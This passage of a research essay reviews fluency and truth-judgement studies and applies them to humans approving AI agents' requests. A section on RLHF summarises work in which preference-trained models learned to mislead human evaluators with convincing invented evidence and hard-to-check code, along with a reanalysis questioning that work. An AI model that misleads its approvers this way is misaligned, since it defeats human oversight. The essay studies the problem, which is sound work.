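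The second experiment, with 47 students in the analysis, trained everyone with print and then varied print and repetition together. The table shows the percentage of obscure statements each group judged true.

| In training, clear print went with | Repeated, clear | Repeated, faint | New, clear | New, faint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 63 | 56 | 54 | 49 |
| Falsehood | 70 | 78 | 55 | 60 |

Training reversed the effect of clear print, but both groups still believed repeated statements more than new ones. The effect of repetition was larger in the group that had learned to distrust clear print. Silva and colleagues suggest that people learn to connect repetition with truth over a lifetime, and that a short training session cannot undo this. They also discuss the possibility that training leaves the old habit intact and adds a new response specific to the training setting. If so, an approver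 might learn to distrust smoothly written requests in the approval tool while still trusting smoothly written emails.

People can change how they interpret ease, even if they can't stop feeling it. In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl statistically separated the ease from its interpretation. They concluded that repetition automatically makes statements easier to process, but that people don't interpret that ease automatically.

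However, these participants learned to reverse a cue that was perfectly reliable in training. An approver of machine-written requests must learn to ignore smoothness, which is equally common in sound and unsound requests. The experiments didn't test this, and it may be harder to learn because no simple rule replaces the old one.

### Whether repetition can make a statement seem fake

In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020) looked for a reversal without any training. They reasoned that people associate social media with widely spread falsehoods, so a familiar statement might seem suspicious there. Participants read 20 statements for two and a half seconds each. They then saw those statements and 20 new ones, and said whether each had been used as fake news on social media. A third experiment left out social media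 and asked half the participants whether each statement was true and the other half whether it was false.

| Question | Participants | "Yes" to repeated statements | "Yes" to new statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used as fake news? (experiment 1) | 49 | 52% | 42% |
| Used as fake news? (experiment 2) | 152 | 56% | 41% |
| Is it true? (experiment 3) | about half of 200 | 69% | 51% |
| Is it false? (experiment 3) | about half of 200 | 40% | 48% |

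In the third experiment, repetition made people less likely to call a statement false, which rules out the idea that it makes them say yes to any question. Corneille and colleagues conclude that people interpret ease according to the setting. But their question about fake news combined whether a statement is false with whether it has circulated. A statement that feels familiar is more likely to have circulated, so participants could have said yes for that reason without thinking it any less true.

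Corneille and colleagues suggest that asking people to look for fakeness might reduce the harm from misinformation. In their experiments, though, repetition made people more suspicious of true statements as well as false ones. Asking an approver "Is this one of the agent's mistakes?" might lead to fewer approvals without improving the choice of what to approve.

### What repetition changes in the decision

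If ease affects belief, it could do so before a person has weighed a statement or while they are weighing it. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, used a diffusion model to separate these. The model treats a judgement as a point that moves, with some random wobble, from a starting position towards one of two boundaries, here "true" and "false". The person answers when the point reaches a boundary. From people's answers and how long they took, researchers can estimate three quantities:

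- the starting position, which is closer to "true" if the person leans that way from the outset (response bias);
- the drift rate, which is how quickly evidence for an answer accumulates;
- the non-decision time, which people spend on things like reading and pressing a key.

In the first experiment, 75 people judged new statements and statements they had seen ten minutes or a week earlier. Repetition moved the starting position towards "true", sped up the accumulation of evidence for "true" and shortened the non-decision time. The effects were smaller after a week.

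In the second experiment, 81 people read a question and then judged a one-word answer to it. When Stump and colleagues analysed only the time spent on the answer, repetition no longer affected the drift rate, but the response bias remained. When they included the time spent reading the question, repetition affected the drift rate again. People may therefore start deciding while still reading. Similarly, an approver may already be inclined to approve before reaching the sentence that reveals the problem.

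"Evidence" in this model means anything that pushes a judgement in one direction, including a feeling of ease, so it can accumulate faster towards "true" without people getting better at telling true statements from false ones. If repetition pushed judgements of true and false statements equally, signal detection analysis would count both the push and the head start as acceptance bias. But the two may call for different remedies. Slowing down should help with a head start, which matters most in quick decisions, but a steady push would continue for as long as the approver kept thinking about the request.

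### When it is reasonable to trust ease

Reber and Unkelbach argue that using ease as a sign of truth is usually reasonable. They follow the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs often enough, and they count better than chance as often enough. On this view, people don't need to know why the process works. German students did better than American students when researchers asked whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. The American students knew both cities, but many of the German students recognised only San Diego and chose it. Recognition helped because newspapers cover large cities more, whether or not the students realised this.

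The argument about ease concerns statements that people have met before:

1. Meeting a statement makes it easier to process later.
2. When people don't know whether it is true, this happens to the same degree for true and false statements.
3. Most of the statements people meet are true.
4. Therefore, most statements that feel easy because of repetition are true, and people who lean towards believing them will be right more often than not.

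Bayes' rule gives the probability that an easy statement is true:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)].

By the second premise, P(easy | true) equals P(easy | false), so these terms cancel and leave P(true | easy) = P(true). An easy statement is therefore more likely to be true than false whenever more than half of the statements a person meets are true.

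How often people are right also depends on how often they go along with the feeling. If p is the share of easy statements that are true and j the share that a person judges true, the person is right with probability

pj + (1 − p)(1 − j).

Reber and Unkelbach take j, the probability that a person judges an easy statement true, to be about 0.6, because 71 students in an earlier experiment judged 59 percent of repeated statements true. If 90 percent of easy statements are true, people who judge at this rate are right 58 percent of the time. If only 20 percent are true, they are right 44 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

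Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons for thinking that most statements people come across are true. Speakers usually say what they believe. Reference works are mostly accurate. A comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia and a professional database found errors in under 2 percent of cases on each. And because the Great Pyramid's height has only one correct figure and any number of wrong ones, people should come across the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. These reasons are plausible, but Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the share of true statements in everyday life.

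Under the second premise, ease is equally common among true and false statements, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is worthless as a cue. Any success from relying on it comes entirely from the high share of true statements. When 90 percent are true, someone who ignored ease and believed everything would be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the people in the example.

A reviewer's objection, which Reber and Unkelbach print in a footnote, leads to the opposite result. The reviewer considered all possible statements instead of only those a person has met. Suppose that one in 1,000 of these is true, and that a third of the true ones but only one in 1,000 of the false ones feel easy. True statements are then over 300 times as likely as false ones to feel easy (the likelihood ratio), and ease raises the chance that a statement is true from 0.1 percent to 25 percent.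 Believing an easy statement would still usually be a mistake. So ease can be strong evidence for a statement that is probably false, and a statement can be probably true even when its ease is no evidence for it.

If 80 percent of an agent's requests are sound and all of them read smoothly, an approver who trusts smooth requests will be right 80 percent of the time, and could easily mistake this for proof that smoothness is a good guide.

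The third premise can fail where falsehoods circulate freely. Corneille and colleagues cite a large study of Twitter by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in which false news spread further and faster than true news. Someone who relied on repetition there might do worse than chance, but Corneille and colleagues know of no data that establish the overall share of falsehoods. Advertisers can also create ease deliberately. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, a study of advertising, notes that they may repeat misleading claims until consumers believe them.

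Even where most statements are true, the argument is a weaker reason to trust polished writing. The pyramid example explains why people would come across the correct height more often, but not why anyone would state it in better grammar. If an author can polish every claim equally without extra effort, readers can't use polish to tell which claims are true and have only the base rate of true statements to go on.

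### True sums feel easier than false ones

The second premise may also be wrong in a way that supports trusting ease. People may find true statements easier to process because they are true, or at least because they know them to be. *Truth feels easy*, a 2021 paper in the journal *Cognition*, reports five experiments with a total of 712 participants. In the first, people rated true statements as easier to read than false ones. A large preregistered replication found the same, but only for statements whose truth people knew.

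The effect also appeared with calculations. People rated correct calculations as easier to read than incorrect ones, and as easier to listen to when they heard them instead. In the last experiment, truth made statements easier to process regardless of how familiar they were. So ease can result from recognising that something is true, which would give people many chances to learn that ease and truth go together.

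Ease is only a useful sign of truth where people already have the relevant knowledge, because believing a statement made it feel easier to process, whether or not it was true. A database administrator who finds a claim about backups hard to process should take that feeling seriously, even before they can say what is wrong. But a mistaken belief could make a false claim feel easier to process than a true one.

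### Whether difficulty makes people think harder

Clumsy prose might also protect approvers by slowing them down and making them think. In 2007, Alter and colleagues reported evidence for this. They gave 40 people the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems whose intuitive answers are wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved more of them. Alter and colleagues argued that difficulty acts as an alarm that switches people from quick intuition to careful reasoning.

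The reported effect of hard-to-read fonts on problem solving attracted interest well beyond psychology, because changing a font costs almost nothing. The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016), a blog post about teaching, describes how schools could use it cheaply with learners at every level. An addendum reports that the result did not hold up in a much larger sample.

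Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people in all. The test had three problems and was devised by Shane Frederick, a co-author of the paper. People solved an average of 1.43 problems in the easy-to-read font and 1.42 in the hard-to-read one. Meyer and colleagues also looked for a benefit that depended on people's cognitive ability, how they saw the problems or where they took the test, and found none. Collins, in *The study that just won't die*, describes a chart in which the 16 repetitions match the pooled average and only the original study shows an effect.

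The hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly, but Meyer and colleagues found little sign that people used the extra time to reason. This is strong evidence against making approval requests hard to read to make approvers more careful. It is less conclusive about clumsy wording, which can make readers work out what a sentence means and not just, as with an awkward font, what the letters are.

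The font experiments do not show whether clumsy prose is a sign that the author was confused, because a font has nothing to do with how well the author understood the problem.

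## Whether clumsy prose gives away weak or invented reasons

The argument's second premise is that when people do the writing, the ease and polish of their prose carry some information about whether their reasons are sound. If that is false, approvers lose little when a machine writes every request smoothly. Clumsy prose might mean that the author doesn't understand the subject, is unsure, or decided first and made up the reasons afterwards. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others. Most of the experiments described so far used single statements, so it isn't obvious that readers respond to ease in longer texts.

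### Long words in whole passages

Readers seem to judge authors more harshly when their prose is difficult. Oppenheimer's experiments on long words, and two more on hard-to-read print, used passages of about 80 to 250 words. Readers of the application essays chose whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were, and these two answers were combined into a score from −7 to 7. The other ratings in the table are of the author's intelligence, from 1 to 7.

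| What made the harder version harder | Readers | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest synonyms in an application essay | 70 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| A more complex translation of Descartes, author named | 39 in this row and the next | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| The same translation, author not named | | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| The original long words of a dissertation abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| A hard-to-read font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
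| A printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The harder-to-read version did worse every time except with the faulty printer. The printer's streaks made the cause of the difficulty obvious, and Oppenheimer thinks readers overcorrected for it.

Oppenheimer's individual results are weaker than he implies when he calls the harm from needless complexity extremely robust. For the application essays, he reports a p-value below 0.05, but the test statistic he prints corresponds to about 0.09. The statistic for the translations corresponds to about 0.06, and the font result is significant only on a one-sided test. The results mostly point the same way, so readers probably mark down needlessly difficult prose, but the size of the penalty is uncertain.

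Readers who knew that Descartes wrote the passage rated its author about 1.7 points higher, whereas the simpler translation raised ratings by only about 0.8. But the complex translation lowered ratings about as much when readers knew the author was Descartes as when the author was anonymous.

Oppenheimer also cites evidence on whether readers are right to use the cue. A 1999 study by Pennebaker and King found that students who used a larger share of long words in class assignments tended to have higher exam grades and SAT scores. Long words were thus a modest sign of ability in real coursework, although Oppenheimer's readers judged writers less able for using them. The two findings are compatible, because Oppenheimer put in long words that the text didn't need, and able students may use theirs well. But a reader who marked down every text with long words would tend to misjudge the better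 students.

In even longer material, how well the ideas connect may matter more than the length of the words. For *Computational Analysis of Speech Clarity Predicts Audience Engagement in TED Talks*, Segal, Lary and colleagues (2026) had a language model score transcripts of 1,239 talks for clarity of explanation and for structure, 50 times each. Clearer talks had more likes and views on YouTube, even after allowing for length and topic, and clarity predicted both better than readability formulas did. But people can like a talk without believing it, and speakers with better ideas may also explain them more clearly.

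### Smooth lectures

Lectures are closer to justifications than trivia are, because a lecturer has to explain something at length. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a video of a short lecture, delivered either fluently or haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more, but they had not. *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2019), a later paper by Carpenter, Northern and colleagues, describes this kind of fluent delivery as "smooth, confident, and well-polished".

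The finding has held up in later work. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues reported the result stated in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, extended the lecture to 22 minutes, again with one instructor delivering it in both styles, and found that delivery affected how students rated the instructor. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* describes the same kind of link in an actual course, where fluent instructors may also have been better teachers.

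The experiments show that people use smoothness as a cue when they judge a whole explanation. They can't show that the cue is usually misleading, because the researchers deliberately removed any link between smoothness and content by having one person deliver the same content twice. Among ordinary lecturers, the ones who hesitate may well know less.

### What hesitation and hedging reveal

There is better evidence that hesitation is informative when people answer questions aloud. Speakers who are unsure of an answer show it through intonation and filled pauses such as "um". Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, found that these signs affected listeners' judgments of how certain the speaker was.

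Hesitation does signal how sure a speaker feels, and listeners use it, but a speaker can feel sure and be wrong. An engineer who has confused two databases may say without a pause that nobody uses copy 2, while a more careful colleague who knows of one old report that might draw on it will hesitate. How well hesitation indicates whether a claim is true therefore depends on how well people's confidence matches their knowledge.

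Writing has no audible pauses, but it does have hedges, such as "I think" and "probably". It is easy to lump these together with bad grammar, since an editor who smooths a text may remove both. They differ in what they tell an approver, as three sentences about the database copies show:

- "Copies is from migration, migration finish already" contains slips of grammar. They suggest that the author was in a hurry or was writing in a second language. Correcting them leaves the claim as it was.
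- "I think finance has stopped using copy 2" contains a hedge, which is part of the claim. An editor who deletes "I think" turns a guess into an assertion.
- "Nobody has read the copies for 30 days, so nobody needs them" has a gap in its logic, because nobody reads an emergency copy until there is an emergency.

Only the gap is a defect of reasoning. It appears in the most polished of the three sentences, and better grammar would not close it. An approver who takes bad grammar as a warning assumes that people who make grammatical mistakes also tend to leave gaps in their reasoning. The research on hesitation does not support that assumption, because it concerns how sure speakers are, not how well they write.

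### Reasons for choices people never made

Confabulated reasons are harder to study because researchers seldom know why someone really did something. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible theory instead of observing its cause. To test this, researchers need some reports they know are invented to compare with ordinary ones.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to produce invented reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a second card hidden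 behind each photograph to hand over the face that the participant had rejected.

Participants noticed 13 percent of these switches at the time, and at most 26 percent when including those they reported in an interview afterwards. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. Researchers have since produced it with other material, including political opinions. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people filled in a survey and then explained their answers, three of which the researchers had reversed.

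Some of the reasons in the face experiment could not have been the real ones. For example, some participants cited dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others still gave their original reason after the switch, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn face praised the woman's smile. Most explanations would have suited either face.

Three raters who did not know which reports followed a switch scored them for emotion, detail and certainty. Reasons for switched faces scored about the same on all three as reasons for faces that people had really chosen. They were no shorter, and participants were no more likely to fail to give one. The one clear difference was that people who had been handed the wrong face questioned their own motives more often. They did so in only 5 percent of the reports on switched faces, so checking for this would miss nearly all the invented reasons.

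### How different the invented reasons sounded

Raters may overlook differences that a word count would find. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) therefore collected new reports from 80 people, again with faces, for *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. They discarded the switches that participants noticed, which left 228 real reports and 163 invented ones. Some participants just gave their reasons, in 20 words on average. Others, whom the experimenter encouraged to keep talking for up to a minute, averaged 97. The table shows how often certain features occurred per 100 words.

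| Feature | Real, short | Invented, short | Real, long | Invented, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 6.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Filled pauses | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Nouns | 9.1 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Positive adjectives | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

Only two differences were statistically reliable. In the long reports, people used fewer nouns and fewer positive adjectives when explaining a choice they hadn't made. The difference in adjectives would make sense if some of the original preference lingered, since people were praising a face they had liked less. But neither difference appeared in the reports from 2005. Johansson and colleagues made more than 50 such comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce two or three "reliable" differences. They acknowledge that neither would remain significant after correcting for this.

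Hedges, pauses, laughter, word length and variety of vocabulary did not reliably differ between the two groups, and a method that compares texts by which words tend to appear together found little difference. The methods were able to detect some differences, since the same analysis found more than 20 between the reports of men and women. *On knowing and motivating one's choices* (Lind, 2006), a student thesis by one of the co-authors, also looked for signs of uncertainty and mental strain in invented reasons and found few differences, which were hard to interpret.

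Failing to find differences does not prove that there are none, but differences of the size measured here would be of little use to a reader even if they were real. Judging by the spread of the scores, the gap in hedging between real and invented long reports is about 0.15 standard deviations. A reader who went by hedges alone would have a d′ of about 0.15 and would correctly sort an equal mix of real and invented reasons about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Going by nouns or by positive adjectives would raise this to 56 or 57 percent. With so few reports, the true gap in hedging could be larger, but probably not large enough to raise accuracy much beyond 58 percent.

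Deliberate lies are a little easier to detect from wording, though mostly for computers. Johansson and colleagues cite research in which untrained people did no better than chance from the words alone, while software got about 60 to 65 percent right. Software that was right 65 percent of the time about both lies and truths would be about 1.9 times as likely to flag a lie as a truth, which is useful evidence but far from decisive.

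### Whether participants really missed the switch

The participants may have noticed the switches and been too polite to say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments that tested this, one with 41 people judging colour photographs and one with 23 judging black-and-white faces. A computer made eight switches for each person, and participants looked at the picture for five seconds before explaining their choice. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing every pair.

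| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Switches that participants reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported switches that they later picked out | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |

Overall, participants later picked out about two thirds of the switches they had not reported. Ten people never mentioned a switch during the first experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway. Pupils widen with surprise, and participants' pupils widened after both reported and unreported switches.

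Reluctance to speak up probably explains some of the original results too. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that varied how competent the experimenter seemed. Participants reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

However, the overall figure of two thirds comes mostly from the colour photographs. With faces, which Johansson and colleagues used, participants later picked out only 29 percent of the unreported switches. They may have noticed more than that, since people remember unfamiliar faces badly, and participants' pupils widened even for faces they neither reported nor picked out later. But pupils also widen with mental effort, so this does not prove that they noticed. Some participants in the earlier studies almost certainly knew they were making up reasons,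 but it is unclear how many.

If they knew, their reasons were closer to play-acting than to sincere confabulation. The distinction does not matter much to an approver, because either way people gave reasons that had not led to their choice, and the wording hardly showed it.

Some participants may have changed their minds when they saw the other face. Their reasons would then be honest descriptions of a new preference, which would explain why they sounded like real ones. In their 2005 paper, Johansson and colleagues instead raise the possibility that people also construct explanations of their real choices afterwards. The reports would then sound alike because all of them were partly invented. The experiments can't settle which account is right, but they show that an explanation can sound ordinary even when it refers to a choice the speaker did not make.

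The results also carry over only partly, because participants were speaking, usually briefly, about a matter of taste with nothing at stake. An engineer who has to invent a technical reason in writing is more likely to get a fact wrong. But the wrong fact, rather than clumsy prose, would then reveal the invention, as the mention of dark hair did when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. An approver could find the error only by checking the reason against the database.

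### How much there is to lose

Clumsy prose never helped approvers much in detecting confabulation, so they lose little of that ability when a language model writes the request. If an agent chose the three copies by their names and added the point about the access log later, its smooth wording would not reveal this. The wording of a human colleague who had done the same very probably would not reveal it either. Models can give explanations that do not match how they reached an answer, but approvers already faced that problem with people.

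Hesitation and hedges, however, do reflect how sure people are. A request that states every claim with the same assurance could hide which one its author was guessing at. The second premise has its best support here, though this support concerns the assured tone of polished text more than its grammar.

On whether clumsy prose reveals incompetence, the experiments mainly show that readers penalise prose they find hard to read. They offer little evidence that the penalised writers are less competent, and the link between long words and good grades suggests that sometimes they aren't. It is still plausible that someone who doesn't understand a storage system will write a muddled request to change it. Muddled prose could therefore be a useful rough sign of incompetence, but these studies don't support a likelihood ratio as strong as the one quarter assumed for halting prose in the earlier example.

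## Why language models write smoothly whether or not they are right

The argument's third premise is that ease of reading and polish are much weaker evidence of soundness when a machine wrote the text. An engineer who writes a request has limited time and attention for both understanding the system and describing it, so there is some reason to expect that if one is done badly, the other will be too. The way developers train language models gives much less reason to expect this.

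### How training produces polish

A language model first learns to predict text. For each word in a huge collection of writing, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and training adjusts it so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. (Models really work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Over a text of N words, training reduces

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log P(word | all earlier words).

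In the sentence "The access log contains no reads from the past 30 days," grammar limits what can follow each word, and a language model learns grammar from almost every page of its training text. The correct number depends on one company's log, which the training text almost certainly doesn't include. An agent that hasn't read the log can write "3 days" as smoothly as "30 days."

Researchers often convert this loss into a score called perplexity and use it to measure fluency. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, tested measures of this kind on written explanations of AI predictions, such as why a program rated a loan applicant a good risk. They found that tautological text, which explained nothing, could score as well as or better than real explanations.

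Prediction alone doesn't favour polish, though. A model with no further training, called a base model, will tend to continue a clumsy forum post clumsily. Polish comes largely from the next stage, post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. If r is the score, the usual assumption is that

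P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This formula has no term for truth. If people choose the tidier of two answers 75 percent of the time, that answer's score is about 1.1 higher, whether or not it is correct. Correctness raises an answer's score only to the extent that raters notice it or prefer something that goes with it.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* shows how much post-training changes a model's style. The researchers had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings, and compared continuations of similar length. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 9.2 percent of the base models' texts and 98.5 percent of the post-trained models'. When the researchers removed a single component from the post-trained models' internal activity, Pangram's detection rate fell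 by 73 to 98 percentage points for 8 of 11 models, while the texts seemed to stay relevant and coherent. Detectors measure how recognisable a style is rather than its polish. Still, if researchers can remove much of the style and leave the content largely intact, the style is unlikely to depend closely on whether the content is right.

### What raters miss

Preference training would strongly favour correct answers if raters reliably spotted errors. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether they do, using 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write one correct answer and several deliberately flawed ones to each question. Crowd workers, a smaller group of experts with master's degrees, and GPT-4 itself then compared the answers in pairs. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins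 and losses, as in chess.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

If two answers' ratings differ by D points, the higher-rated one should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. By this formula, the crowd preferred a correct answer to one with several major errors only 59 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for experts. The crowd also preferred answers with major errors to correct but short ones 58 percent of the time. They chose major errors over bad grammar only 51 percent of the time, so it is an exaggeration to say that they minded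 bad grammar more. GPT-4 chose major errors over bad grammar 63 percent of the time, while the experts strongly preferred bad grammar. The experts judged only 200 pairs, so their figures are less certain.

Some of the errors were obvious, such as one answer's advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress and try "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing. But when Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, the crowd rated short answers with several major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963. This suggests that the crowd mostly missed the errors, rather than noticing and forgiving them. Asking separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language made GPT-4 a better judge of facts but didn't help the crowd.

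*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) finds that style biases machine judges when they evaluate scientific ideas that the researchers rewrote in different styles without changing the content. This matters for training too, because developers sometimes use language models in place of human raters.

An assured tone can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Crowd workers marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers checked 300 examples to estimate the true error rates. The workers found too few factual errors overall and missed more in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and contained fewer claims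 that could be wrong.

The crowd thus gave weight to a misleading cue and ignored one that could have helped. The researchers found fewer factual errors in texts with more complex language, but the crowd's estimates of errors hardly changed with complexity. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks aren't fully independent.

Hosking and colleagues warned that preference training might make models more assertive, because people rated assertive answers higher for quality (a correlation of 0.68). Later evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people's choices in preference data were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. But *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found slightly less certainty in the machine-written explanations than in the human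 ones. The paper on post-trained style also lists hedging as a familiar habit of AI prose. An assured tone is therefore less universal in machine-written text than correct grammar.

### Training a model to convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training makes errors harder to catch. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to test it. Participants judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The reading task had two versions, with reward models based on either judgements of similar arguments or general preferences between chatbot answers.

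| Task | Rise in approval | People's error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. If people had simply become more willing to say yes, they should also have accepted more of the correct outputs. A little algebra shows that they mostly didn't. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, and H and F the shares of correct and wrong outputs that people accept. Then

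approval − error rate = [pH + (1 − p)F] − [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F] = 2pH − p.

If p stays the same, the rise in approval minus the rise in errors is twice the rise in pH, the share of all outputs that are both correct and accepted. With the general reward, pH rose by (9.4 − 7.4) ÷ 2, or 1 point, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong answers. In the programming task, pH hardly changed, and with the task-specific reward it fell by almost 5 points. Both people's discrimination (d′) and their threshold for saying yes fell.

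People accepted more errors after training, mainly for reasons other than smoother sentences. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave its errors away. Training made its arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate named parts, so people relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. The programming result goes against the simple account that people trust what is easy to read, because they accepted more errors when the code was harder to understand.

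A later reanalysis challenged how well these results represent ordinary training. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and that the reward model never received the stories. Under these conditions, the language model could still learn to sound right, but it usually couldn't learn to answer correctly.

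They reran the version with the general reward, using full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed at about 50 in the original. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because human raters can't check long documents either. The reanalysis didn't repeat the human study and covered programming only briefly, but it found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming prompts too.

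The human results remain informative about the narrower case where a model lacks the facts and its training rewards it for being convincing. An agent that can't find out what copy 2 is for could be in that position if its developers trained it on approvals. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. Those models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. So the effect depends on what the training rewards, and developers can now reward correctness directly wherever a program can check the answer.

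### Messages by GPT-4o and by lay writers

The preprint *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read, liked better* makes the most direct comparison of how easy machine and human prose feel to read. It describes four experiments with persuasive messages written by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and by people who weren't professional writers. The human messages were easier to read by objective measures, but in the first two experiments readers found GPT-4o's messages easier to read, liked them more and judged them more truthful.

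The third and fourth experiments tested explanations for this pattern. The third used messages with the same objective reading ease, and the fourth also matched the arguments, in case GPT-4o had chosen more typical ones. The pattern held both times. This evidence is more relevant to polished requests than the experiments on print or repetition, because readers judged whole texts that made similar points in different prose.

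The authors suggest that readers constantly predict how a text will continue, much as a language model does when it writes. If so, a model's prose would feel easy to read because it tends to continue as readers expect, even when its words are long. Readability formulas don't measure this kind of ease, which the earlier sentence about lost hikers also has.

In other comparisons too, readability formulas often score machine-written text as harder to read. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, human debaters' text scored as easier to read than GPT-4's. The machine-written Covid explanations also scored as harder than the human ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that a model's messages persuaded more than those of people paid to persuade, even though the model's had more complex sentences and more difficult vocabulary.

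Language models can write simply when the task calls for it. Sciencenews.dk's *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable* describes an eye-tracking study in which the machine-written versions had shorter sentences and fewer long words. Readers' eyes rested on each point more briefly, which is more typical of skimming. In the blinded trial reported in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, assessors found the model's summaries of medical evidence more readable than the researchers' own. But readers often find model prose easy even when it isn't simple.

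The GPT-4o experiments measured how true the messages seemed, not whether readers could spot false ones. Readers may also have formed a good overall impression of a message and let it affect all their ratings.

An older experiment by Spitale and colleagues did measure how well people spot falsehoods. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that 697 people judged whether tweets were true. They recognised false tweets slightly less often when GPT-3, a 2020 model, had written them (a score of 0.89, against 0.92 for human tweets). Spitale and colleagues also found that people recognised true tweets more often when GPT-3 had written them. People were therefore more likely to believe GPT-3's tweets in general, but not necessarily worse at telling true from false.

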